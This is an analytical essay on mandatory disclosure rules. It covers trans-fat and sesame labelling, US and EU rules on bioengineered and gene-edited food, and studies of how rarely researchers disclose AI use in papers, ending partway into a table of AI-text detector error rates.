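Added sugar is harder to check. A laboratory can measure the total sugar in a fruit yogurt, but it generally cannot distinguish the sugar the maker added from the sugar in the milk and fruit. For such mixtures, the regulation requires the maker to keep records that support the figure on the label. The regulation is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

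### Zero grams of trans fat

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Most of it used to come from partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil that manufacturers had treated to make it more solid. In 2003 the FDA required manufacturers to list trans fat on nutrition labels starting in 2006.

If a serving contains less than half a gram, the rule requires the label to state zero. This covers a negligible trace, but also 0.49 grams, and a person may eat several servings. Total fat is rounded the same way, so a can of cooking spray that is nearly all oil can state zero grams because a serving is a spray lasting a fraction of a second.

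The FDA sets the standard amounts used to work out serving sizes, so a maker can't shrink the serving until the label states zero fat. But if one biscuit weighs between 50 and 67 per cent of the standard amount, the maker may declare either one biscuit or two as a serving. If each biscuit contains 0.4 grams of trans fat, the label states zero for a serving of one. For a serving of two, the maker must round the total of 0.8 grams to 1 gram. Someone who eats five biscuits takes in 2 grams of trans fat whichever serving the maker declares.

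Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods*, looked at 4,340 top-selling products and found partially hydrogenated oil in 9 per cent of them. Of those, 84 per cent were labelled as having zero grams of trans fat, which the rule allowed. The ingredient list on the same package had to name the oil, but a shopper had to know that the oil contains trans fat.

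The label was still useful despite the rounding. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an advocacy group, cites an industry estimate that food makers had cut the trans fat in their products by 86 per cent by 2015. That figure comes from the companies themselves, but the USDA Economic Research Service also records that trans fat levels in the blood of American adults fell between 1999 and 2010. Labels were probably not the only cause, because publicity about the health risk grew over the same years and New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants. In 2015 the FDA went beyond disclosure and decided that makers could no longer treat partially hydrogenated oil as generally safe, which removed most of it from food over the following years.

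Much of this change took place in factories. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff argue that mandatory labels may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose. FDA's original forecast of the benefits of nutrition labels was based on shoppers' behavior instead. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the forecast assumed that some people would read the label, some of those would understand it, and some of those would change their diet, so fewer people would fall ill. If half of shoppers read the label, half of those understand it and a fifth of those act on it, only one shopper in 20 changes their diet. Williams, who worked on food policy at FDA at the time, now thinks that even the agency's modest forecast was too high. But a company that expects to lose one customer in 20 may well change its recipe, and the other 19 would then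 eat less trans fat too.

Disclosure can work even where customers have no alternative supplier. Dranove and Jin report that violations by larger Massachusetts water suppliers fell by 30 to 44 per cent after a 1996 law required those suppliers to mail households a report on contaminants.

### Sesame in the bread

US law requires food labels to declare major allergens. The FASTER Act of 2021 added sesame as the ninth, with labels required from January 2023, according to PolicyRisk. Some bakeries and restaurant chains responded by adding sesame to products that had never contained it. Olive Garden, for instance, added a small amount of sesame flour to its breadsticks.

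Bakeries that make sesame buns and plain buns on the same equipment find it hard to keep every seed out of the plain ones. An undeclared trace could make someone ill and, under the new law, lead to a recall. The bakery could clean the line thoroughly between batches or build a separate one, but both are expensive. It could instead add a little sesame flour to the plain dough and list sesame as an ingredient. Listing sesame without adding it would be false, and in 2024 FDA sent a warning letter to Bimbo Bakeries for naming allergens, including sesame, that were not in its products.

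The FDA has acknowledged that some makers do this. It has said it does not support the outcome, because people with the allergy have fewer safe foods to choose from. But the practice is legal, and the labels are accurate.

The number of customers who avoid the declared ingredient probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. Many shoppers disliked seeing trans fat on a label, so makers took it out. Roughly one American in 400 is allergic to sesame. If a bakery with $10 million in sales lost all of those customers, it would lose about $25,000, or a few times that if whole families switched brands. That may still be much less than the cost of keeping sesame out. The law made failing to declare sesame expensive, but it did not reward bakeries for leaving sesame out.

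## Bioengineered food: labels for a fact that no test can show

A laboratory can measure the fat in a salad dressing, but it may be unable to tell whether the oil came from a genetically modified crop. Sugar poses the same problem. Suppose one farmer grows ordinary sugar beet and another grows a variety genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. A refinery purifies the juice from each crop until almost nothing but sucrose is left, and sucrose from either crop is the same molecule. The modification was in the beet's DNA, most of which the refinery removed.

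The farmer knows which seed they planted. The refinery knows only if it asked the farmer, and a biscuit maker who buys the sugar knows only what the refinery passes on. The evidence of the sugar's origin is therefore in documents. Regulators use the term traceability for records that pass along the supply chain and show how a product was made, whether or not a test could show this too.

People have different reasons for wanting to know whether food is bioengineered. The Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that campaigns for these labels, mostly objects to the farming. Its *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) argues that most modified crops are designed to withstand weedkillers and have greatly increased pesticide use. Shoppers who share that objection have as much reason to avoid sugar from modified beets as modified corn on the cob, while those who worry only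 about eating modified DNA have little reason to avoid the sugar. Whether refined food needs a label therefore depends on whether labels should describe the food or how it was grown. American law mostly requires labels to describe the food, while European law has mostly required them to describe its origin.

### The American rule of 2018

Congress passed a labelling law in July 2016, after three states had enacted their own. The Act bars states from imposing different labels and required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national standard for "bioengineered" food. A food qualifies if it "contains genetic material" that scientists have modified with recombinant DNA techniques, which combine pieces of DNA in the laboratory. The modification must also be one that conventional breeding could not produce and that does not occur in nature. The Act exempts restaurants and very small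 manufacturers, and it does not count meat as bioengineered just because the animal ate modified feed.

USDA had to decide what "contains" means in the law. It asked the public 30 questions and received more than 112,000 responses, according to its final rule, the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018). The law could be read to cover every food made from a modified crop, or only foods in which common tests could still find modified genetic material. USDA chose the narrower reading, and the rule became fully mandatory in January 2022.

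Under the rule, a maker need not label a food if its records show that the ingredients came from a crop that was not bioengineered, that a suitable test found no modified material in the food, or that the food went through a refining process proven to leave no detectable modified material. Once a maker has validated a refining process, it need not test again unless it changes the process significantly.

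The exemption covers a lot of food. The Center for Food Safety estimates that refined products such as sodas and cooking oils account for about 70 per cent of all genetically modified ingredients, but the group represented the plaintiffs suing USDA and does not explain the figure.

Enforcement relies on the maker's own paperwork. The Act prohibits knowingly leaving off a required label and lets USDA examine a company's records, but it gives the department no power to recall a food because the label is missing. An FDA inspector who doubts a fat figure can test the food, whereas a USDA official who doubts an unlabelled soda can only read the maker's files. Under the 2018 rule, those files need to show only that the syrup was refined, not which crop it came from.

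USDA also publishes a list of bioengineered foods to help makers work out which ingredients to check. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*, report that the law requires a yearly review of the list. In April 2024 USDA asked for comments on crops that might have reached the market, including wheat, cowpeas and a purple tomato. It planned to propose changes in July 2026 but had not published a proposal by early August.

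### Undetectable is not absent

In July 2020 a group of retailers and campaigners sued USDA. The district court ruled against them on the refined-food exemption, but on 31 October 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reversed that part of the decision. Judge Daniel Collins wrote the opinion, *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* (2025), for all three judges.

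USDA argued that a food does not "contain" modified material if the approved methods cannot detect any. Collins took "contain" in its ordinary sense, to have something within, and held that whether a substance is present is a different question from whether a particular method can find it. Every test has a limit of detection, an amount below which it cannot reliably detect a substance. Suppose a test on one gram of sugar reliably finds modified DNA only if the gram holds at least 10 fragments. If the sugar has two fragments per gram, the test will usually find none, although a one-kilogram bag holds 2,000.

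The court found support for this in the rule itself. USDA had accepted that a test might not be "sufficiently sensitive", but had not said how sensitive a test must be. It had also written that a better test in future could bring an exempt food under the labelling duty. The department told the court that makers with a validated process would generally have to try the better test, but it could not point to anything in the rule that required this.

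USDA also argued that the law never demands certainty, so a maker who passes the test has proved well enough that the food contains no modified DNA. The argument is reasonable in general, since courts decide most civil cases on the balance of probabilities. It is weaker here because a maker could rely on a validated process for years without retesting the food, even after scientists had developed a test that would detect modified DNA in it.

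The Ninth Circuit refused the plaintiffs' request to require labels on all highly refined foods made from modified crops, so the ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, wrote that chips, sodas and similar products cannot be exempt. But the Act requires USDA to determine the "amounts of a bioengineered substance" that make a food bioengineered, and Collins read this as a power to exclude foods below a chosen level. USDA could even set that level at a particular test's limit of detection. The court could not uphold the existing exemption on this ground because USDA had not relied on it in 2018, and American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

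USDA could therefore end up with much the same exemption. According to the law firm Wiley's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), the government called the mistake "minor" in its brief and argued that the department could adopt the same rule again. Patel and Luo, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, also think a new standard could produce similar results, but say USDA would have to justify the standard with evidence. It would need to choose an amount and explain why a smaller one does not matter. In 2018 it avoided doing so by treating the question as one of definition.

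The plaintiffs lost their challenge to the word "bioengineered", which they had argued shoppers know far less well than "GMO" (genetically modified organism) or "genetically engineered". USDA had conceded that those terms were more familiar, but said that they might cover techniques that the Act's definition leaves out and that it could teach the public the new word. The court found this reasonable, though a shopper who doesn't know the word may still miss an accurate label.

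### "Scan here for more food information"

Congress let makers disclose through words on the package, a symbol, or an electronic link, which in practice meant a QR code. The only text the Act required with the code was "Scan here for more food information", or an equivalent if the technology changed, and a telephone number. The required text did not mention genetic modification.

A code with that caption could just as well lead to a recipe, so shoppers had no reason to treat it as bad news. Checking 30 such products would also take 15 minutes if a shopper needed 30 seconds to scan each code and find the right line on the page.

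Congress had ordered a study of whether shoppers could use electronic labels, and told USDA to "provide additional and comparable options" if they could not. Based on the study, done by the consulting firm Deloitte, USDA concluded that shoppers would not have sufficient access to the information while shopping. It kept the QR code, which it said it had no authority to remove, and added a fourth choice, a printed invitation to text a number "for bioengineered food information". This at least named the subject, but shoppers still needed a phone, and makers could go on using the QR code alone.

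In 2022 the district court held both provisions unlawful. It read the Act as requiring USDA to fix the electronic label, for instance by printing the text-message instructions beside the code. USDA had instead left that label unchanged and offered food makers another option. But the court kept both provisions in force while USDA rewrote them, because it feared disruption for shoppers and food companies.

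USDA did not appeal the finding that the QR code provisions were unlawful, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the district court had read the Act correctly. It decided only that the provisions could not stay in force while USDA rewrote them. Collins accepted that companies needed time, since tens of thousands of products already carried digital links in 2018, but thought a later end date would provide it. He saw no benefit to shoppers in keeping a form of disclosure that USDA itself had found inadequate. QR codes may return, because the Act still lists electronic links as an option, but manufacturers would have to offer shoppers something more than the code.

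### The deadline of January 2028

Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) reports that on 3 August 2026 the district court set 1 January 2028 as the date when the refined-food exemption, the QR code option and the text-message option lose their legal effect. The government had accepted that date for the exemption but wanted to keep the digital options until 2029. The court refused because a delay that long would have been much like leaving them in place. Until 2028 food makers can keep following the 2018 rule.

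USDA told the court that it would propose a new definition of bioengineered food in the summer of 2026 and finish it by the end of the year. A separate rule on digital labels would follow in 2027, after a new study of whether shoppers can use them. By 26 August USDA had not sent the first proposal to the White House budget office for review, according to Haynes Boone, and it appears not to have published the proposal by early December. It still has time to finish before 2028, but not much, because food companies need months to change their packaging.

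If USDA misses the deadline, the Act's own definition will apply with no minimum amount. It would cover sugar with any trace of modified DNA, but a negative test cannot rule out a trace, and USDA could not easily prove that one was there. A cautious refiner would probably label all its sugar from modified beet, while a bolder one would leave the label off and insist that its sugar contains no DNA. The Act defines bioengineered food by what it contains, so it does not clearly settle which refiner is right.

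### Europe's paper trail

The European Union avoided this problem in 2003 by basing the label on a product's origin. Regulation 1829/2003 requires a label on food that contains, consists of or comes from genetically modified organisms (GMOs), whether or not any modified DNA survives. A companion law, Regulation 1830/2003, makes that origin traceable. Each business that sells such a product must tell the buyer in writing that the product comes from a GMO, and must keep records of its suppliers and customers for five years.

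Mayonnaise can be labeled as containing oil from modified soybeans without anyone testing the oil. The importer of the soybeans tells the mill in writing that they are modified. The mill makes a similar statement when it sells the oil, and the mayonnaise maker then has to name the oil's origin on the jar.

| Food | US rule of 2018 | EU rules of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn on the cob from a modified variety | Label | Label |
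| Oil from modified soybeans, with no detectable DNA | No label | Label |
| Cornflakes in which 3% of the maize is modified by accident | No label (allowance of 5% per ingredient) | Label (allowance of 0.9% per ingredient) |
| Beef from cattle that ate modified maize | No label | No label |

Europe does not label every food by its origin either. In both Europe and America, a shopper who objects to growing weedkiller-resistant maize will not learn from a beef label that the cattle ate it.

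A false document could get round the system, and buyers and sellers have less reason to correct each other than they do under a value added tax, where the buyer wants a receipt. A mayonnaise maker gains nothing from a written statement that its oil comes from modified soybeans, because it would then have to print a label that might put customers off. Both the maker and the mill that supplies the oil may be better off if the statement goes missing. The main deterrent is the risk of exposure, which is greatest for a maker that has promised a supermarket chain GMO-free food.

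Inspectors have two ways to catch a false statement without testing the oil. They can test the soybeans before crushing, while the DNA is intact, or they can compare the mill's purchases with its sales. Soybeans yield about a fifth of their weight in oil, so a mill that bought 1,000 tonnes of unmodified beans can make about 200 tonnes of unmodified oil. If it has sold 300 tonnes as unmodified, at least 100 tonnes came from somewhere else. This comparison works only if the inspector sees both the purchase and sales records and nobody has forged them, though forging them would require the help of the mill's suppliers or customers.

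How well the rules work therefore depends on the product. EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to a new regulation, *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), that laboratories can generally recognise plants that carry genes from an unrelated species, the kind of modification the 2003 rules were written for, but that the rules are difficult to enforce for many newer, gene-edited plants. Compliance is also hard to measure for refined oil and sugar. A laboratory survey of supermarket shelves would miss every bottle of modified oil that lacked its label, so finding few violations would be weak evidence that sellers are honest about refined products.

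### Gene-edited crops: a label on the seed

Older genetic modification usually adds a gene from another species, such as a bacterial gene in maize. Gene editing can instead make a small change at a chosen place in a plant's own DNA. Such a change might also arise by chance in a field or through ordinary breeding. If gene editing and natural mutation produce two wheat plants with identical DNA, no laboratory can tell which one was edited. The EU's network of GMO laboratories made this point in a 2023 report.

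In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with newer techniques of this kind counted as GMOs, so the full rules on authorisation, traceability and labelling applied to them. Regulation 2026/1388 changes this for plants that scientists produce by editing DNA or by inserting genes from plants that breeders could have crossed with them. Parliament and the Council of national governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it will apply from 17 July 2028, and the old rules remain in force until then.

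The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. A developer must show that a plant meets set limits on the size and number of genetic changes, and the authorities check the evidence before anyone grows it in a field or sells it. The GMO rules then no longer apply to the plant or to offspring bred from it by ordinary crossing. All other plants fall into category 2 and remain subject to GMO risk assessment, traceability and food labelling.

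Bags of category 1 seed must carry a label, and a public database will list each variety with the technique used to make it. Bread made from category 1 wheat needs no label, and the farmer who sells the grain has no duty to tell the mill. The law records the fact only at the seed stage, where relatively few companies sell the product and the developer has already had to declare it. Anyone further down the chain who wants the information has to ask for it, usually in a contract.

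Supporters mainly argue that if the plants are the same as conventional ones and carry comparable risks, a special label would suggest a difference that does not exist. They also expect economic gains. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* lists crops that cope better with drought and need less pesticide, along with faster and cheaper breeding. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and farm cooperatives, welcomed the law as a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Another argument against a label is that if nobody can catch a false claim, it mainly burdens the businesses that tell the truth.

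Opponents can reply that since 2003 Europe has required labels for facts that cannot be detected in the food. The oil in the mayonnaise is no easier to test than the bread. An inspector can still test the soybeans before crushing, whereas some edited plants cannot be conclusively tested at any stage of the chain. This difference does not rule out labels under the regulation. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers fall in category 2 however small the change, so food from them must carry a GMO label. Where no test can identify such a plant, developers may justify looser standards for the testing method they have to submit, and the label will depend on documents. Lawmakers evidently thought a label could work without a test when they had a reason to require one.

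The strongest objection is that the new rules shift the burden from the company that uses a modified plant, which previously had to declare it, to the buyer. A miller who wants to avoid category 1 wheat has to find out which varieties the farmers planted. Consumer groups raised concerns before the vote, according to Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on 'more innovative plant breeding'* (2026). According to the European Parliament's resolution, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary also objected that the law breached the principle of subsidiarity, which leaves decisions to national governments unless the EU can achieve the aim better.

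The regulation bans category 1 plants from organic farming until the EU has considered further whether they fit organic principles, though a farm does not break the rules if some are present by accident or for technical reasons it cannot avoid. For most shoppers, the organic label will then be the simplest sign that a food does not deliberately contain gene-edited plants, even though it was designed to cover much more than that.

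The American Act reaches a similar result through its definition of bioengineering, which leaves out changes that conventional breeding could produce. USDA has declined to say in general which editing techniques this exclusion covers and intends to consider them as they arise. The Act covers food, not seed, so it requires no equivalent of the European seed label.

### Paying to say "non-GMO"

In both systems, some sellers whose products contain no modified crops want shoppers to know it. Unravelling should begin with them, but a negative test on a bottle of oil doesn't show whether the oil came from a modified crop. These sellers have to keep the crop separate in the field, the truck, the silo and the mill, and then convince shoppers that they did.

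Proving that a food is free of modified crops is therefore expensive. Suppose shoppers will pay 50 cents more for a bottle of oil they believe is free of modified crops, and separate handling and certification cost 30 cents. The oil maker gains 20 cents a bottle by certifying. A cake maker may use the same oil, along with sugar, cornstarch and soy lecithin, which each have their own supply chain. If checking all the ingredients costs 60 cents a cake and shoppers would pay only 50 cents more, the cake maker stays silent even if every ingredient is conventional. A missing "non-GMO" label therefore does not prove that a food contains modified ingredients, just as a missing certificate does not prove that a seller is hiding something when a laboratory charges for proof.

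A mandatory label on modified food is much cheaper, because a company that discloses its use of modified corn does not have to keep that corn separate from other corn. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure from the seller with the unfavorable information, provided that the seller can be made to comply.

American law also bars a company from calling a food "non-GMO" merely because the disclosure rule does not require a label on it. Otherwise, the refined-food exemption would have let a maker of oil from modified soybeans advertise it as non-GMO. Organic certification, however, is enough by itself to support the claim. Both provisions tie the claim to how the food was produced, and the second relies on an existing system of records and inspections.

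Other non-GMO claims usually depend on private certifiers. The best known in the United States is the Non-GMO Project, which filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit case. A certifier paid by the brands it approves faces some of the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, but it has more to lose, since brands pay for its seal only because shoppers trust it. The need to keep that trust is a weaker safeguard for refined ingredients, because a shopper or rival who suspects a false claim cannot expose it by testing the product.

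Natural Grocers, the retailer that gave the case its name, has 162 stores in 20 states and promises its customers not to sell genetically engineered products, including refined oils and sugars from modified crops. Because the 2018 rule left most of these without a label, the company has to investigate them itself, at considerable expense. The Ninth Circuit accepted this expense as an injury that gave the company the right to sue. A label on refined foods would let the stores screen out those products by reading the package. If USDA sets a threshold that restores the exemption, Natural Grocers will have to keep paying for these investigations, even though its suppliers' suppliers already know whether the ingredients came from modified crops.

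## AI use in research papers: a disclosure duty placed on the user

A journal editor who suspects that a chatbot drafted part of a manuscript has no records to check, whereas an inspector who doubts a mill's claims about its soybean oil can compare its purchases with its sales. The author knows, and the company that runs the chatbot may have a log, but it does not report to journals. Journals have therefore relied on authors to disclose AI use. In 2023, within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, two bodies whose guidelines many journals follow, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, said that an AI system cannot be an author and that researchers must state when they have used one.

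Thousands of journals now require authors to disclose AI use, and anyone can read the papers to check whether authors comply. Academic publishing is therefore the largest measured trial of a disclosure duty placed on the user, the person who makes content with an AI system.

### Seventy-six papers in 75,172

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 highly cited journals and 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the study in February 2026. In January 2025 about 70 per cent of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. One of the two, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explains that its editors cannot screen for AI consistently.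 By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

He and Bu estimated AI use without relying on authors by counting the adjectives in abstracts. Chatbots use some adjectives, such as "pivotal" and "intricate", much more often than researchers used to. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 2 per cent of abstracts that people wrote alone and 12 per cent of those that a chatbot wrote. If it appears in 4 per cent of this month's abstracts, the best guess is that a chatbot wrote a fifth of them, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. The actual method, also used in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds the share that best fits all the adjectives at once. It gives an estimate for a group of papers but cannot identify any single one.

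He and Bu repeated the analysis using a list of 110 words typical of AI, a comparison with word trends from before ChatGPT, and a detection program. All three showed a similar rise. The estimates may still be too high if researchers have picked up chatbots' vocabulary from reading their output, and the methods cannot distinguish sentences that AI polished from sentences it invented.

Estimated AI use rose steeply from 2023, at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy. Nearly all these policies allow AI for writing and editing, so that result alone is weak evidence against disclosure rules. A better test is whether authors disclose their use. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1 per cent. Two-thirds of the 76 were in journals with a policy, but about 70 per cent of all the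 journals had one, so a policy seems to have made little difference.

The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. By then the estimated share of AI writing was roughly 17 per cent, about 40 times higher. That ratio is approximate because the sample includes only about 4,500 papers from 2025, of which fewer than 20 disclosed AI use.

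Other estimates of AI use vary widely because researchers define it differently. Siler searched 7.3 million articles from four publishers for 228 telltale words and put the share with some AI influence at 57 per cent in 2025. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes a study in which a detector classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 per cent of biomedical papers from the same year. The lower figure is nearly 30 times the highest disclosure rate that He and Bu found.

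Wang objected in PNAS that He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, that papers take months to appear, and that some authors disclose AI use only on a submission form. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) accepted these limits and said they had not tried to measure the effect of any one policy. They had counted disclosures that readers could see, and one kept in the publisher's files does not inform readers. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether authors are more truthful with editors about using AI.

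### What authors tell editors

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, can check authors' declarations of AI use against software results for the same manuscripts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector from Pangram Labs on the journals' submissions, and it flagged 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter of those who used it did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

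In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for articles published in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal. Their detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles from January 2022 to March 2025, and six of those disclosed AI help with the writing. Some of the flags were surely mistakes. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all the articles, about 70 of the 195 flags were mistakes, and the six would be about 5 per cent of the rest.

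Two larger studies counted disclosures but did not independently measure AI use. JAMA Network, which publishes 13 medical journals, has asked authors about AI since August 2023. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) found disclosures of AI use in 3.3 per cent of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted there, with the rate rising from 1.7 to 6 per cent over about two years. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found disclosures in 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts (5.7 per cent) at the BMJ Group, another medical publisher.

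AlFayyad and colleagues suspect under-reporting because 50 to 76 per cent of researchers say in surveys that they use AI. But researchers who sometimes use AI may not have used it for a particular paper, so the surveys do not show how many authors gave a false answer. Roy Perlis, the JAMA Network editor who led the other study, also thinks AI use is "absolutely underreported", and says journals simply have to trust authors.

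Authors seem to disclose AI use more often on the forms than in published papers. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, that authors declared it in 4.1 per cent of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 15 of the journal's published articles, or at most about 0.4 per cent of those published after the journal began asking. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the form also covers uses such as data analysis, and many submissions are never published. But they support Wang's point that He and Bu missed some disclosures.

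Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI statements in 40 per cent of papers accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 64 per cent of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Some of these statements say that no AI was used, so the share admitting use is lower. Computer scientists are also more at ease with AI than most researchers. Still, the figures show that many researchers will include a statement where their field treats disclosure as routine.

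| Papers | Share disclosing AI use | Independent estimate of use |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited journals, published since 2023 (He and Bu) | 0.1%; 0.43% in early 2025 | About 17% in early 2025 |
| AACR submissions (Evanko and Di Natale; Price) | Under 25% of users | 23% of abstracts in 2024 |
| *JAMA Network Open*, published 2022–25 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 3.1% of flagged articles | 2.7% of articles; 11% in the last month |
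| JAMA Network submissions, 2023–25 | 3.3% | None |
| BMJ Group submissions, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 5.7% | None |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 64%, including some denials of use | None |

### Why authors say nothing

Avi Staiman, who runs an editing company for academics and has trained thousands of researchers to use AI, often asks them why they do not report using it. In an article for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Staiman writes that they mainly fear someone will hold it against them. A manuscript passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. Researchers also trust their own judgment about AI more than their colleagues'.

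Publishers have done little to remove the fear that disclosing AI use will lead to rejection. According to *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, an audit of publishing organisations' policies, only Wiley states that disclosed AI use is not a ground for rejection. At JAMA Network, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected before review than among those they accepted or sent back for revision. This may be because weaker papers rely more on AI, but the finding is still unlikely to encourage disclosure.

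Many authors also cannot tell what the rules require. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 top computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, but that none of the four main societies whose rules they follow specified what a statement should contain. Medical journals differ on where the statement should go. Of 32 journals examined in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, 11 asked for it in the methods section and four in a section of its own, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify a place.

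Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. Respondents usually thought disclosure necessary for inventing hypotheses or generating synthetic data, but rarely for improving a paper's readability. Yet polishing text was among the uses authors disclosed most often in the conference papers. Authors may therefore be disclosing the most innocent uses and omitting the ones readers care about. An author could also comply in good faith with one reading of a rule and break it under another.

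Some authors do not know that they have used AI. Staiman points out that Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into the search, email and word-processing software that universities supply. A researcher may accept a suggested sentence with as little thought as a corrected spelling. Among BMJ authors who disclosed AI use, 13 per cent named a writing assistant, mostly Grammarly, which suggests that other authors used the same program and did not think it counted. Disclosure rules assume that people know what they have to disclose, but some authors do not, like the oil companies that never measured their methane.

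Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, is less sympathetic than He and Bu, who described authors who keep quiet about using AI as cautious. Glynn told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn compares it to hiding a conflict of interest and wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as the one for "light editing". Authors could then no longer blame an unclear rule, though they would probably submit many statements about trivial uses.

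Finally, authors know that editors rarely check. In the deterrence formula from the first section, the chance of being caught is close to zero, so almost no penalty would be large enough to deter them.

### The trust that disclosure costs

The fear of stigma has some basis. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations, such as professors, analysts and investment funds, that either disclosed using AI for a task or did not. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed, apparently because they saw AI use as a less legitimate way to do the work. The loss of trust remained when disclosure was compulsory, and it was smaller but still present among participants who liked technology.

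Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. This gives authors a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. If admitting AI use lowers trust in an author by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20, disclosure preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above one in two.

Newspaper readers also want to know about AI use but would trust the work less because of it. In Pew Research Center surveys, 76 per cent of Americans called it extremely important to know whether AI had written a text, and 56 per cent would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

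Other evidence suggests, by contrast, that disclosure can raise trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which participants rated research abstracts with different disclosures. Abstracts written by a person and edited by AI scored highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI scored lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract carried no disclosure, participants speculated about who had written it. A disclosure statement ended the suspicion and raised trust.

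The results may differ because the two audiences interpret silence differently. If people assume that a silent professor marked the essays alone, admitting to AI use can only lower their opinion of the professor. But when readers already suspect chatbot use, an author who used AI only for editing gains by saying so. Such disclosures start the unravelling, which should spread as readers come to expect AI use. It may not go far, though, because authors cannot prove that they used no AI or only a little.

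Publishers can also try to change what a disclosure means. In November 2026 the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal announced that every published paper must carry an AI statement. The editors, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), say in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. If every paper has a statement, having one no longer singles out an author, and an author who hides AI use must make a false statement instead of leaving a blank. This may help, but BMJ Group and JAMA Network have already asked every author whether they used AI, and very few said yes.

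### Why detection software is a weak audit

Publishers could check papers with software, as the Gujarat experiment checked auditors with a second measurement. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, 2,000 of them written with AI, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 1,800 papers correctly and 80 wrongly, so about one in 23 of the publisher's accusations would be false. It would also miss 200 papers written with AI.

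The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common AI use is. If authors had used AI to write only 200 of the 10,000 papers, the same detector would flag 180 of those and 98 written without AI, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

Some current detectors make far fewer mistakes than this. Researchers measure the rate of false flags by running a detector on pre-ChatGPT text, which people almost certainly wrote. Evanko and Di Natale used abstracts and methods sections that AACR's journals received between 2021 and the autumn of 2022. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the same company's detector in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, and cite the company's own figure for news articles and an outside test by Jabarian and Imas. The last column of the table applies each rate to the 8,000 honest papers in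 the example.

| Detector and text | Human text wrongly flagged | False accusations among 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, cancer research abstracts | 0.22% | 17 |
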